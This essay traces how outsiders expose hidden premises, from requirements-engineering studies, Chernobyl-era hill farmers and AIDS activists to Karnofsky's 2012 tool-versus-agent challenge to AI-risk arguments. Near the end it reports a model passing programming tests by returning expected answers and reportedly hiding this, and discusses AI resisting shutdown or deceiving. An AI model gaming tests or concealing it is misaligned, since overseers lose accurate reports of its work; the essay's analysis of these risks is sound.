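Inspecting a document for defects resembles looking for a hidden premise more than brainstorming does. Niknafs and Berry cite an experiment by Carver and colleagues in which students who had never majored in computing were better at finding defects than computing students. The result is encouraging for novices, but these inspectors were outsiders to computing and not necessarily to the document's subject, so their ignorance was almost the opposite of Berry's.

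Aranda and colleagues describe a study by Kristensson and colleagues in which 12 professional developers, 16 computer science students and 19 business or social science students with no technical training came up with ideas for mobile phone services. The third group's ideas were more original and more valuable, but the other two groups' ideas were easier to put into practice. Similarly, a newcomer may be more likely to raise an objection that nobody has thought of, but specialists may still have to do a lot of work on it, as they did with the off switch.

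### When knowing the subject helped

Aranda and colleagues studied interviews, which resemble an outsider's questioning of an argument more than brainstorming does. They had 14 master's students in Madrid interview a client for half an hour about a product and then spend up to 90 minutes writing down what they had learned. Two researchers played the clients. Each student did one interview about a text-messaging app, which students know well, and another about a control system for a battery-recycling plant, which they don't. Three months later, after a course in requirements engineering, the students interviewed the same clients about a university enrollment system and a stock-trading system.

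The researchers compared each report with a list of 50 to 54 items that a full description would contain. The table shows the average share of items that the students recorded.

| When, and which client | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course, client A | 28% | 25% |
| Before the course, client B | 48% | 51% |
| After the course, client A | 46% | 40% |
| After the course, client B | 85% | 62% |

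Neither round alone showed a significant effect of knowing the subject. Combining the rounds and adjusting for interview order gave familiar subjects an advantage of 7.3 percentage points (p = .005), or about four items on the list. The students did 20.9 points better after the course than before it, though practice from the first round and three months of other study may explain some of the gain. Results differed by 26.7 points between the two clients. Client B spoke with the students in Spanish, their shared native language, while client A used English, a second language for nearly everyone involved.

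These figures suggest that training in how to ask questions matters more than knowledge of the subject, and that the person who answers matters at least as much as either. This is consistent with Berry's requirement that the ignoramus be a competent analyst, but not with the idea that ignorance is itself an advantage, since the students learned slightly less when they knew less to begin with.

But the scoring may have overrated the students who knew the subject. The researchers scored the written reports, so a student who knew how messaging apps work could have listed a feature that the client never mentioned. The interviews about familiar subjects also averaged about 24 minutes instead of 30. Aranda and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts who know a subject infer what the client needs instead of asking. Inference works well for an ordinary app, where the usual assumptions are true.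 If everyone in a field shared a false assumption, analysts who relied on inference wouldn't discover it, and a student who included it in a report would look well informed.

The division into familiar and unfamiliar subjects was not perfect either. Ten of the 13 students in the second round said they were familiar with stock trading, which the researchers had counted as unfamiliar. When the researchers used the students' own ratings instead, familiarity still helped, but the advantage shrank to 5.4 points.

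### Knowing enough to ask

*The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews* (Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi, 2012) examined the interview questions asked by 58 final-year software engineering students, some of whom knew the subject. According to Aranda and colleagues, the students who did not know the subject asked mostly general questions, while those who did asked more specific ones. The difference was small, about a third of a standard deviation.

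A general question may not reveal what an expert left out, because the expert still decides what to mention and may omit the same things again. The surgeons mentioned many more steps once the questions became specific. An outsider who asks how a system works, or why AI is supposed to be dangerous, may get the standard explanation again.

*Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, by Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, reports another finding by Hadar's team. Some analysts who knew the subject well got worse results than they could have because they were overconfident or short of time and did not ask about things that seemed obvious. This supports Berry's explanation more directly than the brainstorming experiments do, because it concerns questions that people failed to ask. Overall, though, Hadar's team found that knowing the subject made interview results more complete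 and accurate.

An older experiment suggests why ignorance might stop people from asking useful questions. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, Miyake and Norman (1978) compared the questions of novices with those of more knowledgeable learners. The novices asked more questions when the material was easy, and the more knowledgeable learners asked more when it was hard. Norman later wrote that the title sums up the paper exactly.

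A novice who reads a technical argument and asks nothing may not have understood it well enough to doubt a particular step, so silence is poor evidence that the argument has no gaps. The need for some understanding may also help explain why so many newcomers ask about the off switch. Everyone has switched off a machine, so people need no training to see that the argument has to address that possibility. A novice has much less relevant experience to help them question an assumption inside a mathematical theorem. However, Miyake and Norman counted questions and did not measure whether the questions revealed anything to the person answering.

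A structured method may make up for part of an outsider's lack of knowledge. Aranda, Dieste and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru in which 30 people interviewed experts about their decision rules. When both groups could ask whatever they liked, experienced analysts did only about 9% better than novices, and the difference was not significant. Novices who followed a structured interview did better than both groups. The surgeons' interviewers had also followed a structure.

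Experience is a poor substitute for such a structure. In 12 studies with 124 participants, Aranda and colleagues found no relationship between how much an analyst learned about an unfamiliar subject and their years of experience in interviewing, requirements work, programming or professional life generally. On familiar subjects, interviewing experience helped, but years of professional experience had a moderate negative effect.

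## Hill farmers and AIDS activists who questioned the experts

In the software experiments, the outsiders brought little besides their ignorance of the subject. The sheep farmers in the north of England and AIDS activists in the United States who questioned scientists in the 1980s also had little scientific training, with few exceptions, but they knew things about sheep and about patients that the scientists needed to know. Sociologists have argued ever since about what these two cases imply for outsiders in general.

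### The three-week ban

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the burning reactor at Chernobyl onto the hills of Britain. The government first said there was no danger. On 20 June it banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and North Wales from moving or slaughtering sheep, and said the ban would last three weeks. Similar bans followed elsewhere. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that the bans covered more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the country's flock.

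The three-week forecast rested on a reasonable argument. Lambs excrete about half of their caesium every 12 days. Officials had measured 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, and the limit was 1,000. At that rate, a lamb would fall below the limit in a week and reach about 450 after three. But this works only if the lamb stops taking in caesium, so the argument depends on the new grass being clean.

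Officials accepted that premise because of research on lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so tightly that roots can't take it up. The Cumbrian fells, or high hills, are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it. Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), explains that scientists had studied peaty soils too, but only to see how deep caesium sank and how it eroded, not whether it stayed chemically available to plants. The Macaulay Institute, a soil research institute in Scotland, gives the same explanation in *Radiocaesium*.

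In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and scientists took about two years to find their mistake. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years.

The forecast depended on the premise, which officials did not state. Scientists looked for an explanation because the readings stayed high, and no farmer's question brought the premise to light. Wynne interviewed the farmers at length, and his 1992 paper does not report that they predicted years of contamination from the start, although Waldman, in *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, says they did.

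Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem and warned the government, but that its advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. If so, people in a neighboring discipline could have supplied the missing premise within weeks. But they said this afterwards, when the mistake looked obvious, and the experiments on the curse of knowledge are a reason to be cautious about such memories. *Thirty years after the Chernobyl accident* (2016) lists the binding of caesium in soil among the subjects that advanced significantly because of the accident, which suggests that this was less settled in 1986 than it looks now.

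### What the farmers knew and what they asked

The farmers correctly questioned other assumptions, mostly about sheep. Scientists wanted to test whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral, on the ground would bind caesium, so they fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of bentonite. The farmers objected that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly gave up the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

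Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. This assumed there was grass to spare. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Farmers also said they could not get officials to understand that keeping the lambs would harm the next year's crop of lambs.

The farmers' most searching question was where the caesium came from. The contaminated area lay close to the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists said they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of a slow-decaying form of caesium to a much faster-decaying one. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. The farmers asked for measurements taken on the fells before 1986 to check the official claim that there had been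 no significant contamination earlier. The ministry sent a document with only later data, and then some earlier data from the coast, but nobody had taken measurements in the nearby hills before 1986.

So the farmers had found a claim with a gap in its evidence. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. But this didn't prove the farmers' own explanations. Many of them believed that Sellafield was the main source, and some suspected a deliberate cover-up.

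Nisbet describes another assumption that lasted much longer. The limit of 1,000 becquerels was suitable for an emergency, but officials left it in place for two decades without reconsidering it. Farmers, their unions and livestock traders kept asking how long the restrictions would last. When the food safety agency finally reviewed its policy, prompted also by new international guidance, it calculated the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of the lamb. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1, and the agency concluded that the controls were no longer worth keeping. The farmers had not expected this. For most of that time, they and the other groups consulted had preferred to keep the monitoring because it reassured customers.

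### Why nobody listened to the farmers

Farmers pass on what they know by word of mouth and apprenticeship, so they had no documents to show. Officials treated all farms as alike, even though the farmers knew of differences within a single valley. Wynne also blames the confident tone of official statements. Scientists who had just been wrong about the three weeks, and had not admitted it, were equally sure about Sellafield. Nisbet adds that officials offered reassurance because they assumed ordinary people could not cope with uncertainty.

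The farmers also kept many doubts to themselves. Some had relatives and neighbors who worked at Sellafield, and they refused to voice their suspicions in media interviews. Others thought it pointless to argue with people who had the technical knowledge. An expert at a public meeting could easily have mistaken their silence for agreement.

Not everyone interprets such cases as Wynne does. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book of similar studies, found mainly that local people had trouble understanding the science and distrusted experts. That finding doesn't conflict with the farmers having been right about fences and grass. They were most reliable on matters they had experience with, and much less reliable about where the caesium came from.

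### Patients who would not follow the protocol

AIDS activists had more success, partly because researchers needed patients. The first dispute was over AZT, which became the first approved drug against HIV. In 1986, researchers gave AZT to 145 patients and an identical-looking placebo to 137 others. Neither patients nor doctors were supposed to know who got which. Epstein reports in *Impure Science* (1996) that 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died by the time a safety board's findings ended the trial early.

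Activists objected that such a trial could succeed only if enough people in the placebo group died or fell ill. They and others also doubted the assumption that patients would take the pills they were given and nothing else. Patients in Miami opened their capsules and tasted them to find out which they had, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. After the manufacturer made the placebo bitter too, patients took their pills to chemists for analysis. There were also rumors that patients were pooling their pills. If a patient on AZT and a patient on the placebo share their pills equally, both get the same treatment, and researchers learn nothing by comparing them.

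The researchers had a good reply. Blood tests found AZT in few of the placebo patients, and sharing would make a useful drug look less useful, so it could not explain why AZT did so well. But the reply does not address other ways the secrecy could have been broken. John Lauritsen, a writer who wrongly denied that HIV causes AIDS, argued that staff could tell from laboratory results who was on AZT and might have looked after those patients better, which would make the drug look more useful than it was.

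Activists next challenged the rules about who could join drug trials. Researchers wanted "clean" data from patients who were as alike as possible, so they turned away people who had unusual test results or took other medicines. Researchers at one New York site screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of the drug ddI and found three eligible. Terry Sutton, who was going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of a drug to treat it because he had already tried another drug. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a later trial. The demand for clean data gave patients reasons to delay treatment or to lie about the medicines they took.

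The trials also left out many of the people who would eventually need the drugs. The figures for women in this table come from a count by New York activists, and the others from a 1989 *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

| Group | Share of US AIDS cases | Share of participants in the main federal trials |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino patients | 42% | 20% |
| People who injected drugs | 28% | 11% |
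| Women | 9.8% | 6.7% |

### Learning the language first

Angry demonstrations got the activists into meetings, where they needed technical knowledge to be useful. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they acquired it. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and wrote film scripts, stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. Brenda Lein took home a stack of papers on a single drug, about a foot high, and did not understand a word. After about ten readings, she concluded that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing.

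Many of the leading AIDS activists were white, middle-class and well educated, and some of their allies were doctors or scientists. Even so, it took them time to become good at discussing the science. Douglas Richman, a virologist, said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first lecture. He later called Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

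Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal trials, picked up the activists' research agenda at a conference in Montreal in 1989. She disagreed with much of it, but she was surprised to learn that the researchers weren't already doing many of the things the activists wanted. She showed it to other statisticians and later invited activists to their meetings.

The statisticians could explain why the usual rules were too strict. Assigning patients to treatments at random makes other medicines and illnesses equally common in both groups on average, so researchers can still credit a difference between the groups to the drug. A varied group may make the difference harder to detect, but the result will apply to more people. David Byar of the National Cancer Institute added that doctors needed to know whether patients with abnormal test results could tolerate a drug, since these patients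 would get it after approval.

The researchers had assumed that a valid trial needs very similar patients, though their own statisticians knew this was false. Rebecca Smith, one of the activists, said that statisticians had been trying to make many of the same points for years. Some cancer trials already did not require similar patients. The activists' main contribution was to make the error hard to ignore, because researchers could not fill their trials without patients' cooperation.

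Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines. Officials also adopted an activist proposal called parallel track, which let people who could not join a trial get a promising drug while the trial went on. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, said there had been great concern that parallel track would leave trials without volunteers, but that he had changed his mind. Activists became voting members of the committees that oversaw the research.

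The activists changed their minds too. In 1988 some of them had written that it was unethical to give a placebo to any seriously ill people. After working with the statisticians, nearly all the treatment activists came to accept placebos where no treatment was known to work, since a short trial with a placebo can be the fastest way to find one. Many later called their earlier position naive. Their objection to placebos had come mostly from a gap in their own knowledge. The same people had objected to the entry rules, often with equal conviction, and that objection had exposed a gap in the researchers' argument.

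Giving way to public pressure also had a downside. In 1989, American researchers stopped a trial of AZT in people without symptoms after about a year, because fewer patients on the drug had developed AIDS. One of them said they would have been "strung up on trees" if they had withheld the result. European researchers thought the long-term benefit was still uncertain and continued a similar trial, Concorde, until 1993. In that trial, people who started AZT early lived no longer than people who waited.

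### Local knowledge and plain ignorance

The sociologist Harry Collins, who had retold both stories with Trevor Pinch (the farmers' story is in *The science of the lambs*), later argued that the phrase "lay expertise" was a mistake. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people with no expertise in a field from people with one of two kinds. Contributory expertise is enough to do the field's work, while interactional expertise is enough only to discuss it sensibly with the people who do it.

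On this view, the farmers were experts on hill sheep who had no formal qualifications. The scientists were the outsiders when they put up their fences, and they needed enough interactional expertise to learn from the farmers. The activists began with knowledge of what patients would put up with, and then acquired interactional expertise in medicine. Both groups had relevant knowledge, so neither is a good example of what people can achieve through ignorance.

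Unlike the farmers, the smart ignoramus of the software teams doesn't know the subject. A farmer who knows how sheep behave behind a fence can say that a premise is false, but someone who has never seen a sheep can only ask whether fencing them in makes any difference and rely on the expert to notice that the answer is uncertain. The question may still be worth asking, but the expert is more likely to dismiss it, and the asker won't know whether the expert was right to do so.

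Most people who ask why we can't just switch off an AI are in the second position. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and institutions, was closer to the farmers' position when she asked whether anyone would be able and willing to press the switch. The technical argument relies on assumptions about how boards and companies behave, and people who study them can check those assumptions.

Expertise in one field can also give people too much confidence in another. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses experts who pass judgment on fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who made claims about vitamin C that medical researchers rejected. Such experts may lack the skills needed to notice their mistakes. Ballantyne does not object to all work outside one's field, since many important questions belong to several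 fields at once, but he thinks experts should usually be much less confident outside their own.

In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a prominent expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, argued that HIV could not cause AIDS. Epstein explains that one of his reasons was a real puzzle. The virus seemed to infect only a tiny fraction of the immune cells that AIDS patients were losing, so it was hard to see how killing those cells directly could do so much damage. Researchers could not fully explain this, though later work on other infected cells explained part of it. But they had strong evidence of other kinds that HIV causes AIDS, and Duesberg was wrong. He had treated a gap in the explanation of how HIV causes AIDS as a refutation of the claim that it does.

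Ballantyne's warning applies to judgments more than to questions. If Duesberg had just asked how so few infected cells could do so much harm, he would have raised a problem that other researchers took seriously. The warning also applies to alignment researchers, whose arguments include claims about economics, politics and how organizations behave.

### When a community changes its mind

The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) and earlier work that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. High caesium readings in June implied clean lambs in July only on the assumption that caesium behaves the same way in peat as in clay. If everyone in a community shares an assumption, nobody in it is likely to notice it. Criticism from outsiders who don't share the assumption is therefore part of what makes a science objective.

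Longino sets four conditions for such criticism to work. There must be recognized places to voice it. The community must respond to it, so that beliefs can change over time. Critics and the people they criticize must share some public standards that both can appeal to. Intellectual authority must also be roughly equal, so that no view wins or loses because of its holder's power, though Longino allows for differences in what people know.

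The farmers had public meetings with officials, which partly met the first condition, but the scientists did not respond to the farmers' points about fences and grass. The two sides also shared few standards, since officials wanted documents and the farmers offered experience. The activists eventually came close to meeting all four conditions. They sat on committees, and both they and the researchers accepted that a controlled trial should settle whether a drug worked. Because they shared this standard, the activists could win the argument about eligibility and lose the one about placebos.

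But the activists got a hearing partly by bringing more than a thousand protesters to the research agency's headquarters and by speaking for patients who could refuse to enroll in trials. Longino's conditions describe how criticism ought to work once people are listening, not how critics without such power can get a hearing.

### Outsiders in larger numbers

Famous cases are a biased sample, because few people write books about outsiders whose objections had no effect. Two large studies avoid part of this problem, although both are about scientists rather than laypeople.

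In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied contests in which companies posted research problems online for anyone to solve. They analyzed more than 12,000 scientists and 166 problems from 26 firms, most of which had already tried to solve the problems in their own laboratories. The judges did not know who had submitted each solution. Solvers were more likely to win the further their field was from the problem's. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to the different perspectives and methods that people from distant fields bring.

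However, the solvers chose which problems to attempt. A chemist who enters a biology contest has probably seen that a method from chemistry might work, and the many chemists who saw no such method stayed out. So the result does not mean that a randomly chosen chemist would do better than a biologist. The companies had also already identified and written up the problems, whereas someone who exposes a hidden premise has to find a problem that the experts don't know they have.

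In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active. They compared the small subfields where these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the subfield, while other researchers published 8.6% more on average. The additional papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

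Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a star scientist who is still alive. Few of the stars who died had held the editorial or funding posts that would have let them keep rivals out, so many newcomers had probably stayed away by choice, much as the farmers at the public meetings kept quiet without being told to. But an outsider in this study is anyone who had never written a paper with the star. Most were trained life scientists, and some may have known the subfield well, so the result shows that qualified people defer to a star but is little help in judging the value of questions from people who know nothing of the subject.

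## Why not build a tool instead of an agent? A question from 2012

Holden Karnofsky had a doubt about the argument for AI risk for about five years before he pressed it in public. In 2007, he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and met people who introduced him to the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He did not understand why they assumed that advanced AI systems would be agents, as he recalled in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). At first he gave his doubt little weight because he felt unqualified to judge, much as some of the Cumbrian farmers thought it pointless to argue with scientists.

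GiveWell (2010) called the risks from AI enormous but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. The institute's supporters kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it. By 2012 Karnofsky had examined a very large share of the institute's public arguments and discussed them at length with supporters, some of whom dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. He had no training in AI, but he knew more about the subject than most people who ask about the off switch. Like the AIDS activists, he had learned the field's language first. He also had some influence over donors, which gave the institute a reason to answer.

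### What Karnofsky asked

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) compared advanced AI to Google Maps. The program scores many possible routes and displays the best one. If you don't like that route, you can change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't designed to get you to take the route, so tricking you would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky described two kinds of program that both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the second step in nearly all modern software, so he thought a tool should be the default picture of advanced AI too. He asked why the institute expected an agent.

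*Tools versus agents*, a response to the post, illustrates the idea with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI might propose two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If it is a tool, a person can read the plans and reject the first, whereas an agent would carry out whichever scored higher.

The institute's writers had already discussed oracles, AIs that only answer questions. But Karnofsky found that they usually pictured an oracle as a confined agent with its own goals and a reason to escape. His tool had no goals, so it didn't need to be confined.

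### The missing premise

In Karnofsky's summary, the institute argued that an AI far more intelligent than people might arrive within 20 to 100 years. It would try to maximize a utility function, a score that ranks outcomes, and people couldn't stop it. Since most such functions would lead to disaster, somebody had to work out in advance how to write a safe one.

The argument depends on the claim that the AI will maximize something, but includes no reason to believe it. Some theorists hold that any rational agent must maximize something, but that would not show that an AI has to be an agent. The hidden premise is roughly that people cannot get the benefits of advanced AI without making it an agent, or that they will make it one anyway, and either claim would be enough to fill the gap.

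If both halves were false and people only ever built tools, the main reason for funding the institute's research would disappear. A tool might calculate that disabling its off switch would help with some task, but it would only display this plan. It would have no reason to resist shutdown or deceive anyone. Its makers could test it, reject bad suggestions and try again, so they would not need a perfect utility function before switching it on. Other worries would remain, since people could still use a tool to do harm.

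Supporters often referred Karnofsky to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro for the argument that an advanced AI would have certain goals. Karnofsky found that the paper assumes the premise he disputed, because its introduction defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

In conversation, some people had told Karnofsky that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably turn the program into an agent. He answered that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to act to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend what to collect next.

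The third defense was that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky didn't rule this out, but he argued that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent would hardly slow down to apply the institute's theory, so it would make more sense to work on stopping such people. His argument assumes that everyone who builds agents will be that reckless. A company that wants its agent to be both useful and safe could use the theory.

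### Yudkowsky's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft of the post. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put the one about tools in the second group. Yudkowsky published a detailed reply in June 2012.

Yudkowsky first argued that a safe tool would require the same specialists as a safe agent. Both need a model of the world, and their designers have to work out how the system will identify the user within it. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks an expert in optimizing orange sales could not help a banana company. This is a reasonable defense of the institute's usefulness, but it gives no reason to think advanced AI will be an agent.

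He then argued that tools are also dangerous. A general planner can't examine every possible action, so its recommendations depend partly on which plans its shortcuts happen to find. It may also need abilities far beyond those of a route planner. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20. A machine that did better than those researchers would have to do original research and write its own programs.

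People might also be unable to check the answers. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Designers could reward the system for reports that people understand and that turn out to be accurate, but that can also go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer gets a perfect score because it eliminated the disease at no cost.

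The example works only if the system chooses its words for their effect on the patient. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to choose a plan and then describe it, without considering what the description would make anyone do. Yudkowsky had still found a real gap in Karnofsky's proposal, because nobody knew how to turn the English instruction "describe the plan to the user" into a specification for a very capable machine.

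In his third argument, Yudkowsky explained why the institute had not dealt with the question before. Nearly everyone who thought about AI risk found a different solution obvious and expected the institute to discuss it. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that valued a certain kind of complexity. Pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed tools, and there was no mention of tools in the leading textbook's three and a half pages on AI risk. Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky to have some compassion for what the institute had not yet addressed.

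He had a point, since a small organization can't predict which question each newcomer will want answered first. But besides proposing a solution, Karnofsky had pointed out that a step in the institute's own argument lacked support. Writers have to support their premises, even if they don't have to discuss every proposal readers might make.

Yudkowsky gave some of that support in the same part of his reply, where he pointed out that most software acts without a user's approval. Computers reallocate memory on their own, and trading programs place orders too fast for anyone to approve them. People notice the programs that show them options because those programs are visible. This was direct evidence against Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool.

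Finally, Yudkowsky argued that comparing the risks of different designs takes years of study, and that people without that training don't know what they are missing. That may be true, but an outsider can't easily distinguish this argument from a refusal to answer.

In the comments, Yudkowsky noted that the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to improve Netflix's recommendations was a blend of 107 algorithms, so it would be hard to say why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of seeing why. He later gave up this optimism about understanding complex programs.

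### Why tools might turn into agents

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, Bostrom discussed tools and oracles at length. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group guide, lists his example of a calculator as an oracle that is already superhuman at one narrow task. Bostrom worried that a tool's powerful search for plans can find dangerous ones nobody anticipated, and that the search itself might start to behave like an agent. He suggested that an explicit agent could be more predictable, since its designers would know where to find its goals. But they would have this advantage only if they could write the goals in, which they can't do with systems that learn their behavior from training.

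*Tools want to become agents* offers a simpler reason. If you ask a tool for the best plan using the resources you have, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may often be to let it act.

The essayist Gwern made the economic case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). As software gets faster, the person who approves its decisions accounts for a larger share of the delay. Suppose a decision takes two seconds, one for the software and one for the person. Making the software ten times faster cuts the total to 1.1 seconds, and no improvement to the software can cut it below one. Removing the person as well cuts it to a tenth of a second.

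People might accept the delay if human involvement improved the results, but Gwern doubts that it will for long. In chess tournaments where people and computers played as teams, the people contributed a great deal at first. But from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run should learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. And an agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern acknowledges that this holds only if the agent can learn when to hold back. The argument concerns performance, not safety, so someone could accept it and still prefer a slower, less capable tool.

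### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler challenged the premise in a different way. He argued that people want services from AI, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. Developing new AI systems is also a service, and AI can take over more and more of it. The technology could then improve faster and faster through many specialized systems, without any of them rewriting itself. Anyone able to build a self-improving agent could use the same technology to build these services first, so Drexler saw no compelling reason to build the agent.

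A translation system might know a lot about history, chemistry and human psychology, but its task would still end with the last sentence of the text, and efficient training would discourage it from spending effort on anything else. Drexler used the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence, since under that thesis a superintelligent system could also have a small goal that it soon completes. Unlike Bostrom's sand-counting machine, the translator would have no reason to keep running once it finished.

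Unlike Karnofsky, Drexler allowed for agents. His services include some that perform a limited task, and he admitted that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expected somebody to build a general agent eventually unless others prevented it, because so many people want to. The services would make such an agent easier to build, though he hoped they would also help to control it.

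His claim that such agents offer no compelling value is the weakest part of the case. It may be true of an economy as a whole, which can buy each service separately. But someone who just wants to be richer could get a lot of value from an agent that earns money with hardly any supervision.

### What the spread of agents shows

Companies did choose to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive predicted in January 2025 that agents would join the workforce that year, and that Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around them. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Gwern's economic prediction was right, and Karnofsky was wrong to expect that advanced AI would work as a tool by default.

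Karnofsky was partly right that the calculation can be separated from the action. The same language model can suggest a command in a chat window or, with a little extra software, run it. But the separation gives less protection than he hoped, because anyone with access to the model can add that software. People were connecting OpenAI's GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release in 2020.

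His claim that there was no reason to expect trickery has fared worse. He was imagining programs written by hand, but developers now train models, and training can reward behavior that nobody asked for. Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and users said it hid this in other files. The model was working as an agent, so the case doesn't show that a system limited to displaying options would do the same.

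The agents of 2026 also fit Drexler's model in some respects. Most work on a task somebody has set and then stop, which is closer to his services than to a single machine rewriting itself in pursuit of an open-ended goal. But in July 2025, two OpenAI researchers boasted of using their latest agent to train a better version of itself. Drexler had expected AI to speed up AI research, but he thought general agents had no natural role in it. The spread of agents supports the second half of the premise, that people will build them anyway, but it does not show that people had to build them or that tools would have been no safer.

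### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky considered AI risk an outstanding cause for philanthropy. Yudkowsky's reply was not the main thing that persuaded him. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he used to assume experts had strong reasons for ignoring the institute, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them.

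Then Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in AI. Many of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the risk and had not thought about it. When *Superintelligence* came out, he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools against the book, which made him doubt that the argument was important.

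Karnofsky had concluded that no field could claim real expertise on these risks. If he was right, the silence of AI researchers was weak evidence about whether advanced AI has to be an agent. It was better evidence against his theory of why they were silent.

His 2016 account also gives technical reasons, which bear more directly on the premise. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He now thought this might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had also realized that the new learning methods made it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers. He still thought tools had some potential, but now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

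Karnofsky went on to lead grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, which began to fund work on AI risk, and later joined Anthropic. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, his work there is designing the company's policy for handling increasingly capable models. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the odds of things going well at roughly even, though he thought humanity was handling the arrival of advanced AI about as badly as possible.

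### Whether the institute had seen the premise

The institute knew of the question before Karnofsky published it. In 2008, Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that only answers questions would need goals to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to learn and pick a good answer out of a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague, because Google Maps also picks a good route out of many bad ones without having goals.

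So insiders knew they were relying on the premise and had a reason for it, but, as Muehlhauser conceded, they had not written a defense that an informed outsider could assess. The gap was mainly in their explanation. Part of the premise may have been harder for them to see, because Omohundro's definition and the usual picture of an oracle made it difficult even to describe a planner without goals.

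The argument also had a gap, because the reason they had written down did not establish the premise. People were already discussing a better reason, that people would build agents because agents are useful, as the point about a race for power. Carlsmith's version states this reason in its first two steps, which cover people's ability and incentives to build goal-directed systems, so critics can now dispute it directly.

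## Would a superintelligence not know what we meant?

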